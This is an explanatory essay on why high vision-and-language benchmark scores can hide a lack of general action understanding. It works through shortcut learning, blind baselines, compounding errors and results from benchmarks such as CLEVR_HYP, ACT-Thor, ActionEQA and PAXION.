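# Why high benchmark scores on vision-and-language tasks can mask a lack of consolidated action understanding

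## What it means to understand an action, and what a benchmark score shows

Vision-and-language models are AI systems that work with pictures or video and text together. Researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with an agreed scoring method. Many benchmarks concern actions. A model may have to answer questions about a cooking video, predict what happens when someone pushes a block, follow directions through a building, or move a robot arm on instruction. Sampat, Patel and colleagues (2022) surveyed this work in *Reasoning about Actions over Visual and Linguistic Modalities*. They found that the best models did reasonably well on "carefully crafted benchmarks" but lacked a consolidated understanding of actions. The models were "dataset-specific", and progress on one task did not help with the others.

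Consolidated action understanding means having one body of knowledge about an action that applies across tasks, objects and settings, rather than a separate skill for each dataset. This knowledge includes what the action requires, what it changes, what it is for and where it comes in a sequence of actions.

### What there is to know about cutting a potato

The survey classifies reasoning about actions by what a model is given and what it has to infer. To predict an effect, for example, the model is given cut potatoes and the action of frying, and should infer that the result is crisp, golden pieces. To explain a change, it is given a carrot without its skin and should infer that someone peeled it. To choose an action for a goal, it is given cake batter in a pan and the goal of a baked cake, and should infer that the batter needs 20 to 25 minutes in the oven at 350°F. To order actions, it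 should place peeling a banana before eating it.

A person who knows what peeling does can use that knowledge to predict its result, recognise it as the cause of a change, choose it as a step in a task and put that step in the right place. A model may instead have learned these as four unrelated skills, because each benchmark comes with its own training data.

Sampat and colleagues listed the knowledge involved in cutting a potato. The potato must be solid and the knife sharp. A cutting board and a bowl for the pieces help but are optional. The effect is slices, cubes or strips, depending on the cut, and the goal is usually a meal. The cook may cut a finger, which will bleed and hurt, or find a worm or fungus in the potato and need to throw away part or all of it. Any peeling comes before the cutting, and frying, roasting or baking comes after. If the pieces will not be cooked right away,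 they should soak in water so that they do not blacken.

These entries are connected. Someone who knows that the knife must be sharp to cut the flesh can work out what a blunt one will do, and why a sharp one is dangerous to fingers, without learning either as a separate fact. Sampat and colleagues recommended that the field build a single "umbrella task" to cover the whole chain, from intentions and preconditions to imagined outcomes and even social consequences.

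### The scores of 2022

The survey also collected the best model score and the human score, where one existed, for 21 datasets. A few rows give the flavour:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Find the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another | 88.5% | 100% |
| TRANCE | List the changes that turn one scene of objects into another | 70.0% | 89.1% |
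| CLEVR_HYP | Answer questions about a scene as it would be after a described action | 70.5% | 98.4% |
| RecipeQA, ordering | Put the photographs of a recipe in order | 70.3% | 64.0% |

In the RecipeQA row, models outscore people on two of the benchmark's three picture tasks, including ordering the photographs. Yet the same survey found that models lack a general grasp of actions, so scoring above people on these tasks was evidently not enough to demonstrate one.

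These figures are all out of date. In November 2026, *VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 1,000 four-choice questions about fast actions such as a football dribble, where the decisive moment typically lasts 0.9 seconds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 80.8% correctly from one frame per second, and 88.1% when it could request closer looks. These are strong scores, but Gemini 4 Argon also wrote the questions. In addition, one frame per second gives roughly one picture of an event that short, so the 80.8% scored without closer looks may partly reflect cues other than the action itself.

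Other recent results are less favorable. *ActionLens* (2026) tests whether models can tell who is doing what in clips of two people. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored 25 points below people, and 13 of 16 models picked the wrong person's action more often than random guessing would.

"Dataset-specific" has also changed its meaning since 2022, when it described a network built or tuned for one benchmark. Researchers now run the same general model on many benchmarks, and *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) even compares such models as robot controllers. But one model could still handle each kind of test in a separate way, so we still have to ask, as in 2022, whether what a model does well in one setting carries over to another.

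### Four things a test can check

"Consolidated" is too vague to measure as it stands. It becomes measurable when broken into four expectations about behaviour.

*The answer stays the same when irrelevant details change.* A potato cut on a blue board ends up in pieces just as it would on a white one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for testing language software and calls a check for this property an invariance test. One such test swapped the place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is a complaint, and one commercial system failed on 20.8% of the cases.

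*The answer changes when the action changes.* If the cook uses the same knife to peel the potato, the potato does not end up in pieces. Researchers often test this with a minimal pair, two items that differ only in the feature under test, such as a video and its reverse. The benchmark Minimal Video Pairs uses nearly identical clips that share a question but need different answers. As *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains, a pair counts only if the model gets both clips right, so a model that misses the difference and gives both the same answer scores zero. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports scores of 40.2% for the best models of that year, 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. Researchers have to test both sameness and change, because a model that always gave the same answer would pass every invariance test.

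*Known steps can be recombined.* A model that has seen peeling, cutting and frying separately should be able to handle all three in sequence. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes an earlier test of this idea, CoGenT, which checks whether a model has learned colour and shape separately enough to handle new combinations of them. An equivalent test for actions would recombine steps, tools and objects.

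*Knowledge carries over to new objects and places.* Anyone who can cut a potato at home can cut a turnip in a neighbour's kitchen. Benchmarks for navigation and household robots therefore distinguish seen environments (the rooms or buildings in the training data) from unseen ones. Sampat and colleagues reported that six of their datasets include some check of generalization, such as a new domain, a changed camera angle or questions with more steps than those in training.

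### The models and the tests

Two kinds of model matter here. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text or a match score: given a photograph of a bare carrot and the question of what happened to it, it might write "someone peeled it". A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy, that is, a rule for choosing movements, built on a VLM. Given a camera image and the words "put the bowl in the drawer", it produces motions of the arm. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes such a policy as

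$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's sense of its own position. $A_t$ is a short run of upcoming movements, which the robot carries out before it looks again.

Researchers usually test either kind with an *in-distribution test*, whose items come from the same source or generator as the training data. For example, a team might collect 10,000 clips from one cooking channel, train on 9,000 and test on the other 1,000. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training and test data, such as test clips filmed in a different kitchen.

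TRANCE has such a shift built in, because its scenes can be rendered from other camera positions. In *Reason-RFT*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on TRANCE. It scored 82.2% from the training camera, but only 54% to 55% from the left or right. (Their scoring differs from the survey's, so the 82.2% can't be compared directly with the 70.0% above.) Some of the drop probably comes from the side views being harder, since OpenAI's GPT-4o, which took the test *zero-shot*, meaning without training on TRANCE examples, also fell, from 42.6% to between 28% and 30%.

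A *shortcut* is a cue that lets a model answer correctly on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A common example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy version, in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures from the same source, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape would have fitted the original data equally well, as would one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so no test on pictures from the same source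 can distinguish these three rules.

Robots take shortcuts too. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and ran it on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Where each scene went with a single task, its *success rate*, the share of attempts in which the robot reaches the goal set by the benchmark, was as high as 99.6%. Where one scene allowed several tasks it was 9.8%. They trace this to an inequality:

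$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side measures how much information the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ share once the scene $v$ is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction remains given the scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is close to zero, and the model can fit the training data without using the words.

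Hiding an input also works as a routine check. A *blind baseline* is the score a model reaches without the image or video. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, measured one on a benchmark of questions about simulated houses, such as the colour of a bathtub. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%, a model that received only the question scored 48.8%, and the full model scored 64.0%. The question-only model therefore achieved about two thirds of the full model's gain over the most common answer.

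The problem persists. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six widely used benchmarks when the images were removed. But it is avoidable. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a blind model solved only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. A high blind score shows that a model can pass the test without the images, but does not show that it ignores them when they are provided.

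In a *stress test*, testers change one aspect of a task to see whether a model still performs well, for instance by leaving an unused frying pan on the counter in a clip about cutting. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish three designs. Testers can compare scores across subgroups of an ordinary test set, move the whole test to new conditions, or alter single items and compare the answers before and after.

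### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark consists of kitchen clips from one source that stop just before the end, and the model has to predict what the food will look like. In every clip, the only tool in view is the one the cook is using. Model A bases its prediction on what the hands do to the food, while Model B uses the tool, predicting chopped food for a knife, peeled food for a peeler and browned food for a pan. Both models get the occasional blurred clip wrong, and both score 90%.

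| Test (all figures invented) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips from the same source | 90% | 90% |
| An unused pan stands on the counter | 89% | 48% |
| The cook peels with the knife instead of cutting | 85% | 3% |
| The cook peels, cuts and fries; training clips had one step each | 80% | 31% |
| Someone cuts herbs with scissors in a garden | 76% | 12% |

Testers could not separate the two models by adding more clips from the same source, because both rules give the same answers on those clips. Model B's rule is reasonable, since the survey's own list of useful knowledge about actions includes the facts that knives go with cutting and ovens with baking. These associations are true, but they are not enough to identify an action when the tool appears without its usual action or the action is done without its usual tool.

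Real models also diverge in this way, and the cause can be much smaller than a different hand-written rule. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes how training starts. The models scored equivalently on ordinary tests but behaved differently under stress tests, in applications from medical imaging to language.

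The 90% score is good evidence of how the model would do on more clips from the same source. To treat it as evidence of understanding, we also have to assume that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, a property social scientists call construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Across 56 benchmarks, model rankings agreed as closely between tests of supposedly different abilities as between tests of the same one, so a label such as "reasoning" may be a poor guide to what drives the score.

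We make the extra assumption about people all the time, and it mostly works. A cook who correctly answers ten questions about cutting, peeling and frying almost certainly does not believe that a pan on the counter turns potatoes golden. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) states that a test designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. Model B fails this condition because it makes a mistake that people don't make, so no human examiner would think to write a question about it.

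## Predicting what an action will do in new pairings and two-step questions

Testers can check directly whether a model knows what an action does by showing it a scene, naming an action that nobody has carried out yet, and asking for the result. The picture doesn't show the result, so the model has to work it out. They can make the task harder by naming two actions when the model trained on one at a time, or by pairing a familiar action with an unfamiliar object.

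### One item from CLEVR_HYP

Sampat, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *CLEVR_HYP*, built 175,000 such items from computer-drawn scenes of four to ten cubes, balls and cylinders. The action adds an object, removes one, moves one or changes a property such as colour. In one item, the action is to paint the small green ball cyan. The question is whether the scene then has as many cyan spheres as it has yellow cubes to the left of the purple object. A model has to:

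1. find the small green ball;
2. change its colour to cyan and leave everything else as it was;
3. count the yellow cubes to the left of the purple object;
4. count the cyan spheres, including the new one;
5. compare the two counts, which are equal, and answer yes.

There was one cyan sphere too few before the painting, so a model that ignored the action would wrongly answer no. Sampat and colleagues kept only questions whose answer changes with the action. This prevents a model from answering correctly by ignoring the action, but on a yes-or-no question, a model could still work out the answer for the unchanged picture and then give the opposite. The baselines probably did not do this, since models of the time answered ordinary questions about such pictures almost perfectly, and no baseline came close to that accuracy here.

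Each training item had one action and one kind of question. One extra test used two actions, such as moving the purple object onto a red cube and then painting it cyan. A second used two-part questions, such as how many objects are either red or cylinders.

The four baselines differed in how they handled the action. RoBERTa, a text model, received a written description of the scene. LXMERT, a vision-language model, received the picture, with the action and the question joined into one text. A third system generated a picture of the scene after the action and passed it to LXMERT. The fourth turned the original picture into a scene graph (a list of objects, their properties and their positions), translated the action into a short program, ran the program on the list and answered from the result. *Learning Action-Effect Dynamics for Hypothetical Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (Sampat, Banerjee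 and colleagues, 2022) later added a fifth system, which learned a representation of each action by comparing scenes before and after it.

| System | One action, simple question | Two actions | Two-part question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (RoBERTa) | 57.2% | 53.3% | 55.2% |
| Picture and joined text (LXMERT) | 63.9% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| Redrawn picture | 64.7% | 55.6% | 58.7% |
| Scene graph | 70.5% | 64.4% | 66.5% |
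| Learned action representation (2022) | 76.4% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| People | 98.4% | 96.2% | 96.6% |

With two actions, LXMERT lost 14.7 points, the scene-graph system 6.1 and people 2.2. Much of the difference between the two systems probably comes from their design. The scene-graph system uses hand-written functions for operations such as "remove", and it runs two operations in the same way as one. LXMERT had to learn everything from examples of single actions. It also had to process longer text, since the two-action descriptions average 18.6 words and the single-action ones 12.6.

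### How much of the drop is multiplied error

A lower score with two actions does not by itself show that a model has trouble combining them. Suppose a model gets any single action right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets two in a row right in

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

of cases, three in 73% and ten in 35%. The model handles each step as well as before, but has more chances to slip.

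Errors may not be independent. If the model fails mainly on cluttered scenes, its errors will tend to fall on the same items, and it may get both actions right in as many as 90% of cases. If its errors never coincide, the figure is 80%. In general, for a model with reliabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the two steps,

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1 \;\le\; P(\text{both right}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2).$$

A score below the lower limit means the model handles at least one of the steps less reliably when it is part of a pair. A score between the lower limit and the product $p_1 p_2$ suggests the same, but could also result from how the errors are spread.

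CLEVR_HYP allows this check because both papers report accuracy separately for each kind of action. For the scene-graph system, accuracy is the share of actions translated into exactly the right program: 65.9% for adding, 88.6% for removing, 91.2% for changing a property and 69.4% for moving an object across the floor. The "expected" columns below show the products of the single-action accuracies.

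| Pair of actions | Scene graph: expected | Scene graph: measured | 2022 system: expected | 2022 system: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, remove | 58.4% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Add, change | 60.1% | 64.7% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Add, move | 45.7% | 57.5% | 51.0% | 63.2% |
| Remove, change | 80.8% | 85.5% | 90.1% | 91.6% |
| Remove, move | 61.5% | 66.4% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Change, move | 63.3% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 67.1% |

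The measured score is at least as high as the product in 11 of the 12 comparisons and only 2.5 points lower in the other. The two-action test therefore gives no real evidence that these two systems have trouble combining actions. They struggle with adding and moving objects even when each action is tested alone.

LXMERT had the largest drop, from 63.9% to 49.2%. It goes straight from picture to answer, so there are no single-action figures to multiply. If the second action were the only new source of error, a reliability of 77% per action would be enough to explain the drop. The scene-graph system's average over single actions is close to 77%, so multiplied error could account for LXMERT's drop too.

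None of this shows that the systems have a consolidated understanding of actions, because a system with four unrelated routines, one per action, would also score close to the product.

### Known actions on new objects

When every item has just one step, a drop in score cannot come from errors multiplying across steps. *ACT-Thor* (Hanna, Pedeni and colleagues, 2022) is a one-step test set in a simulated house. The model gets a robot's view before an action, for example of a plate in its grip, and a command such as "break". It must pick the view after the action from four pictures. Two of the wrong pictures show the same plate after a different action, such as throwing. The third shows a broken plate in a different kitchen.

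A model therefore needs both the first picture and the command. One baseline ignored the command and chose the candidate most similar to the first picture, and another used only the command. Both scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. People chose correctly 81.4% of the time on a sample of 210 items, so some outcomes are evidently hard even for people to tell apart.

The dataset has 4,451 items, with 12 actions and 20 kinds of object. One of the two best models represents each action $a$ as a matrix $M_a$ and predicts

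$$\hat{v}_{\text{after}} = M_a\, v_{\text{before}},$$

where $v_{\text{before}}$ is a list of numbers that an image network extracts from the first picture. The model picks the candidate whose own numbers best match the prediction. The other feeds the picture and the action into a small neural network.

Hanna and colleagues then tested both models on rooms and objects left out of training. Both did fairly well in new rooms. On new objects (laptops, cups and books), they reached about 70% with an image network trained on tasks in the same simulated house, but less than 60% with CLIP, a general network trained on images and captions. Since the score depended on the image network, part of the failure may come from not recognizing the new objects rather than not knowing what the actions do.

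Accuracy varied widely between actions. With the better image network, the matrix model scored 99% on dropping and 41% on opening. Only two kinds of object in the dataset open, and at least one of them was in the test set, which leaves at most one for training. A model that has seen only one kind of object open is unlikely to distinguish the effects of opening from the features of that object. But scarce data doesn't explain every low score, because the same model scored only 45% on pulling, and the robot can pull all 20 kinds of object.

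### Predicting an outcome and naming its cause

The systems discussed so far were small networks trained for one benchmark. In *ActionEQA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 34 general vision-language models zero-shot on 8,795 four-choice questions from recordings of real robots. Half the design concerns the direction of inference. In some questions, the model sees the scene before an action and picks the picture that shows the outcome. In others, it sees the scenes before and after and picks the action.

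The other half concerns how the question describes the action. It may state a goal ("put the lemon on the plate"), a motion (tilt clockwise around the X-axis) or a motor command, which is a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall with 58.4%, against 95.6% for people. Averaged over the robot datasets, its scores were:

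| Description of the action | Predicting the outcome | Inferring the action |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 66% | 75% |
| Motion in words | 43% | 43% |
| Motor command | 50% | 73% |
| All three | 53% | 64% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that models are better at inferring past actions than at predicting outcomes. The difference averaged 4.3 points across all 34 models. A model with consolidated knowledge of an action should do about equally well on both tasks. People did, scoring 96% on prediction and 95% on inference.

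However, most of Gemini's advantage on inference comes from the motor commands, where a model may be able to find the answer without looking at the pictures. The wrong options are altered copies of the true list, with signs reversed, the largest movement deleted or the numbers in the wrong places. The true list therefore tends to resemble each wrong one more than the wrong ones resemble each other, and a model could use this to pick it out. Claude Opus 4's results are consistent with this. It chose the right motor command 72% to 74% of the time, but the right description in words, which Bao and colleagues derived from the same numbers, only 25% to 29% of the time. They regard the weak scores for motions in words as the main bottleneck, but the comparison with motor commands may exaggerate that weakness.

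The 9-point difference for goals does not have this problem, and *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by some of the same researchers, supports the same conclusion. It gave 30 models sequences from simulated household tasks, such as opening a fridge and dicing a steak. The models either ordered shuffled pictures to match a list of actions or ordered shuffled actions to match the pictures. With five actions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got the whole order right 34% of the time for pictures and 44% for actions. People scored 86% and 88%.

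In both benchmarks, though, models predict by choosing among pictures and infer by choosing among pieces of text. Comparing several similar pictures may be harder for models than comparing several sentences. If so, the difference in performance would be weak evidence about their knowledge of cause and effect. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of option for both tasks.

### The purpose of one action and of many

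Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced CFG-Bench in *Beyond Description*, a set of 19,562 questions about 1,368 videos of people doing everyday and outdoor tasks. Some questions ask why a person performs a single action or performs it in a particular way. Others ask what overall goal connects several actions scattered through the video. Models answer in free text, and a language model scores the answers out of 10.

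Liu and colleagues conclude that models are better at the purpose of a single action than at the overall goal. Their scores support this for 15 of the 19 models, sometimes by a wide margin. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, for example, scored 5.31 for single actions and 3.41 for overall goals. But the two strongest models show the opposite pattern. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.29 for single actions and 6.48 for overall goals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.18 and 6.15. People also did better on overall goals, with 9.51 against 8.83. Trouble connecting actions into a goal therefore looks more like a weakness of particular models than of vision-language models in general.

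Even the strongest models scored far below people on the benchmark as a whole. On five-choice questions about the immediate result of an event, Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.4% correctly and people answered 98.1% correctly. On questions about the order of events, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.8% and people scored 96.0%.

CFG-Bench also gives a reason to be careful with multiple-choice scores. One group of questions describes a change in the person's goal and asks how their actions would change. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.1% of these right when it could choose from a list, but scored only 5.31 out of 10 when it had to write the answer. The two scales are not equivalent, and half of the written mark is for detail, so a correct but short answer loses points. Still, people scored 9.11 on the written version. Liu and colleagues think a list of options lets models infer the most plausible text without relying much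 on the video, which seems to me to explain at least part of the difference.

### Longer sequences

With more than two steps, accuracy sometimes drops more than compounding errors would predict. In ENACT, GPT-5 ordered the pictures correctly 33.6% of the time with five actions. If every step were equally reliable and errors were independent, each step would be correct about 80% of the time, since $0.804^5 \approx 0.336$. Accuracy with nine steps should then be about 14% ($0.804^9 \approx 0.14$), but GPT-5 scored 5.0%.

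This comparison is flawed because longer items also have more pictures to choose from at each place in the order, which makes each step harder. But people faced the same longer lists, and their score fell only from 85.7% with five actions to 84.0% with nine. GPT-5's accuracy on individual transitions also fell from 64% to 47%, while people's stayed at about 95%. So the longer items are not hard in themselves, and GPT-5 more likely loses track of the scene as changes accumulate. Robots that have to recombine known movements may have the same problem.

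Another case comes from *MineExplorer* (2026), in which models act in the video game Minecraft instead of predicting outcomes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.7% of the single-step tasks and 23.9% of the tasks with two to four steps. Four independent steps at 77.7% would give 36%, so compounding errors alone would not explain its score even if all the longer tasks had four steps. The same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 74.2% and 19.5%. The weaker GPT-5.2 scored 45.8% and 9.8%, and compounding errors could explain its lower score because they would give between 4% and 21% on the longer tasks. The individual steps in the longer tasks may be harder than the single-step tasks, which could explain why Claude and Gemini scored lower than compounding errors would give, so these results are weaker evidence than ENACT's.

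*EmbodiedLab* (2026), published in October, tests newer models on a related task, in which they watch a laboratory bench through three cameras and operate a robot to find things out. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 35.7%. But a model that can try something and look at the result has less need to predict it, and poor control of the arm can make a run fail as easily as poor prediction can. So we can't tell from these scores how far the late-2026 models have closed the gap on ActionEQA, where a 2025 model has the best result.

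## Verbs and reversed actions in images and short videos

To predict what an action will do, a model first has to recognise the action. But a model can score well on ordinary caption tests without recognising actions, because captions also name objects. Suppose it has to pick, from a thousand captions, the one for a picture of a girl lying on grass. If it recognises girls and grass, it will probably succeed without knowing what "lying" means, since few of the other captions mention both. Researchers have therefore built tests in which the objects stay the same and only the action differs. The scores from 2021 and 2023 are out of date, but the disputes over how to interpret them apply equally to the tests of 2026.

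### One sentence and two pictures

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduced SVO-Probes, a set of more than 48,000 picture-sentence pairs covering 421 verbs. SVO stands for subject, verb and object. Each sentence comes with a picture that fits it and at least one that differs in the subject, verb or object. If the sentence is about a girl lying on grass, the other picture may show a puppy lying on grass, a girl sitting on grass or a girl lying on a beach.

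The model receives one picture and one sentence and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well they match. Anything from 0.5 up counts as "match". Hendricks and Nematzadeh gave equal weight to accuracy on fitting and mismatched pairs, so a model that always answers "match" gets 50%. The best of their seven model variants scored 69.5%. Their base model did as follows:

| What differs in the mismatched picture | Accuracy on fitting pictures | Accuracy on mismatched pictures | Average |
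|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4% | 39.5% | 67.0% |
| Verb | 93.8% | 27.8% | 60.8% |
| Object | 94.4% | 52.4% | 73.4% |

This model is biased towards "match": it accepted 72% of the pictures with the wrong verb and 48% of those with the wrong object. That bias can't explain the difference between the two, because it would affect both. Rare verbs don't explain it either, since verbs were the hardest part at every level of frequency in the training captions. Nor were the swapped verbs much closer in meaning to the originals than the swapped objects were. "Cut" and "break" were among the hardest verbs for all the models.

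The tendency to answer "match" probably comes partly from the training data. Web captions often describe their pictures only loosely, so a model can learn to accept a loose match. When Hendricks and Nematzadeh trained the same model on a smaller, hand-annotated set of captions, it rejected 55.5% of the wrong-verb pictures instead of 27.8%. It also accepted fewer of the fitting pictures, so its overall score rose only from 64.3% to 68.0%. Even this version rejected wrong objects more often (73.4%) than wrong verbs.

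### Filling in a hidden verb

Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, disputed the conclusion that such models have a poor grasp of verbs. Using a method they call guided masking, they showed four models of the same generation pictures from SVO-Probes with the fitting sentences, but hid the verb, as in "A person ___ on a trail". They counted an answer as correct if the model's five most likely words included the original verb in any grammatical form. The models succeeded 73.9% to 74.6% of the time, although they had rejected only 19% to 23% of the wrong-verb pictures on the matching test.

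Beňová and colleagues describe the matching scores, which averaged about 46%, as below random guessing. The average is this low partly because every pair had the same weight and about two thirds were mismatches, so a model that nearly always answers "match" will score below 50%. When matching and mismatched pairs are weighted equally as groups, the same results come to between 57% and 59%, close to the 60.8% from 2021.

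The two methods still give different results, partly because of how the models were trained. All four learned to predict hidden words in captions and to reject mismatched captions. The mismatched captions came from random other pictures and usually named the wrong objects, so the models seldom needed the verb to reject them. Match scores may therefore understate a model's understanding of verbs, which is a general risk with tests of this kind.

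The other reason is that filling in a gap is easier in a way that has little to do with the picture. For "A girl ___ on grass", a model's five guesses might be *sitting*, *lying*, *standing*, *playing* and *walking*. The model would be marked right for a picture of a girl lying down and for one of a girl sitting, even if it could not tell the two apart.

In a control by Beňová and colleagues, the four models still found the verb 60% to 63% of the time with the whole picture hidden, only 11 to 15 points lower than with the picture visible. BERT, the text-only model from which all four started, found it 36.1% of the time. The models therefore got most of their score from general knowledge of language and from having trained on captions.

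I think both sides are partly right. The models did connect verbs with pictures to some extent, and the matching test missed some of this ability, but 74% is far too high an estimate of it. A more informative test would be to show a model both pictures with the same gap to fill and check whether its first guess changes from "lying" to "sitting".

A model can also answer the matching test correctly for the wrong reason. LXMERT, one of the four models, correctly rejected "The person ran on the trail" with 98.7% confidence for a picture of someone walking. But a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to the decision highlighted "person" and "trail" rather than "ran". When the verb was hidden, LXMERT's first guess was "walking".

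### The same clip forwards and backwards

A still picture can show whether someone is sitting or lying, but often not whether a door is opening or closing. In *PAXION*, Wang, Blume and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of knowledge with ActionBench, which uses short clips from Ego4D, filmed from the point of view of the person acting, and Something-Something v2 (SSv2), which shows simple events such as a book falling.

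In the antonym task, the model is given a clip of a falling book and must choose between "Book falling like a rock" and "Book rising like a rock". In the reversal task, it is given the correct caption and must tell the original clip from the same clip played backwards. In a control task, the wrong caption names another object, such as a cellphone instead of a book. Without this control, poor results on the action tasks might only reflect the model's unfamiliarity with this sort of footage.

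Guessing gives 50% on each task. Three video-language models did well on the control but scored close to chance on the two action tasks. The first column below gives their averages over both action tasks and both collections.

| Model | Original | Extra module, usual training | Extra module, Paxion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 48.9% | 55.3% | 73.5% |
| InternVideo | 51.3% | 67.7% | 85.9% |
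| CLIP-ViP | 57.0% | 59.2% | 75.4% |

The human participants, who were the researchers themselves, averaged 89.0% on samples of 50 items. Their scores ranged from 96% on SSv2 antonyms to 78% on reversed Ego4D clips. Some actions, such as wiping, look much the same in both directions.

The other two columns show results after Wang and colleagues attached a small module to each model and trained only the module, using ActionBench's training clips. Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The usual loss for such models is low when they place each clip close to its own caption and far from the captions of other clips. Most other clips show different objects, so a model can get a low loss by recognising objects.

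A later comparison of video encoders (the parts that turn a clip into numbers) fits this explanation. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measured how similar an encoder's numbers are for a clip and its reverse, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. On SSv2, the similarity was 0.85 for VideoPrism, which was trained partly by matching clips with text, and 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, which was trained by predicting hidden parts of a video. A low similarity shows that the encoder's numbers change when the clip is reversed, but a model built on that encoder may still be unable to name the action.

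Paxion adds two losses to the usual one. The first includes the antonym caption among the wrong answers, so the module also has to place the clip of the falling book far from "Book rising like a rock". The second trains the module to tell a clip from its reverse, given the caption. Wang and colleagues left out clips whose first and second halves look alike, since they would be hard to tell from their reverses.

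### What the extra training taught

The two added losses are nearly the same as the two test tasks. The test clips are new, but they come from the same collections as the training clips and have the same kinds of wrong answer. So a gain from about 50% to about 80% could mean that the models understand actions better, or that they have learned this test.

After Paxion training, the three models averaged about 88% on antonyms in both collections, but only 64% on reversed Ego4D clips and 74% on reversed SSv2 clips. In the reversal task, both options have the same caption, so the model needs the video. In the antonym task the captions differ, and a model could learn that "Book rising like a rock" is an unlikely caption for any clip. This may explain part of the larger gain on antonyms, though reversal is also harder for people. A blind baseline, which sees only the captions, would help test this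 explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used InternVideo to test transfer to other tasks, first with more training on each new task. One task was to choose among 18 actions that depend on the order of events, such as "approaching" and "moving away", with object names hidden. Paxion scored 51.2% on this task, against 42.5% for the module with the usual training. On NExT-QA, a set of five-choice questions about causes and the order of events in videos, the scores were 57.0% and 48.0%.

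These are useful gains on questions unlike the ActionBench items. But the clips for the 18 actions also come from SSv2, and for NExT-QA the researchers trained the module on NExT-QA itself. Paxion also has a component that combines the module's output with the original model's, so the new losses may not account for all of the gains.

In the harder transfer test, the models trained on SSv2 and then had to name actions in two other video collections without more training:

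| Version of InternVideo | Moments in Time, 305 actions | Temporal-Kinetic, 32 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.3% | 57.7% |
| Module with usual training | 9.9% | 24.7% |
| Paxion without the combining component | 4.3% | 16.3% |
| Full Paxion | 21.6% | 49.7% |
| Full Paxion, with its predictions added to the original model's | 23.9% | 58.1% |

Full Paxion did worse than the unmodified model on both collections. Without the combining component, it did worse even than the module trained without the new losses. Wang and colleagues describe the last row as positive transfer, but the improvement is tiny. On Moments in Time, 0.6 points is about 12 of the 2,000 test clips.

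Some of the loss may come from the wording, since the options here were single words such as "bouncing" and the training captions were longer phrases. Still, the Temporal-Kinetic actions emphasise reasoning about time, where better knowledge of actions should have helped most. The high ActionBench scores therefore show that these models could learn to tell such actions apart in familiar footage, but they are poor evidence of a general understanding.

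Training on one kind of wrong caption and testing on another is more informative. *InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with cooking videos. In one test, the model picks the right caption from ten that differ in the action, such as whisking or cracking eggs. In another, it picks the caption with the steps in the right order.

The starting model, ViCLIP, scored 14.7% on the verb test. Training with captions that had swapped steps, but none with changed verbs, raised this to 28.1%. Conversely, training with changed verbs raised the score on order from 30.0% to 40.0%. In a separate comparison, which seems to have used both kinds of wrong caption in training, the scores were 45.1% on verbs and 44.7% on order. So a bit less than half of the gain on verbs appeared without any training on changed verbs.

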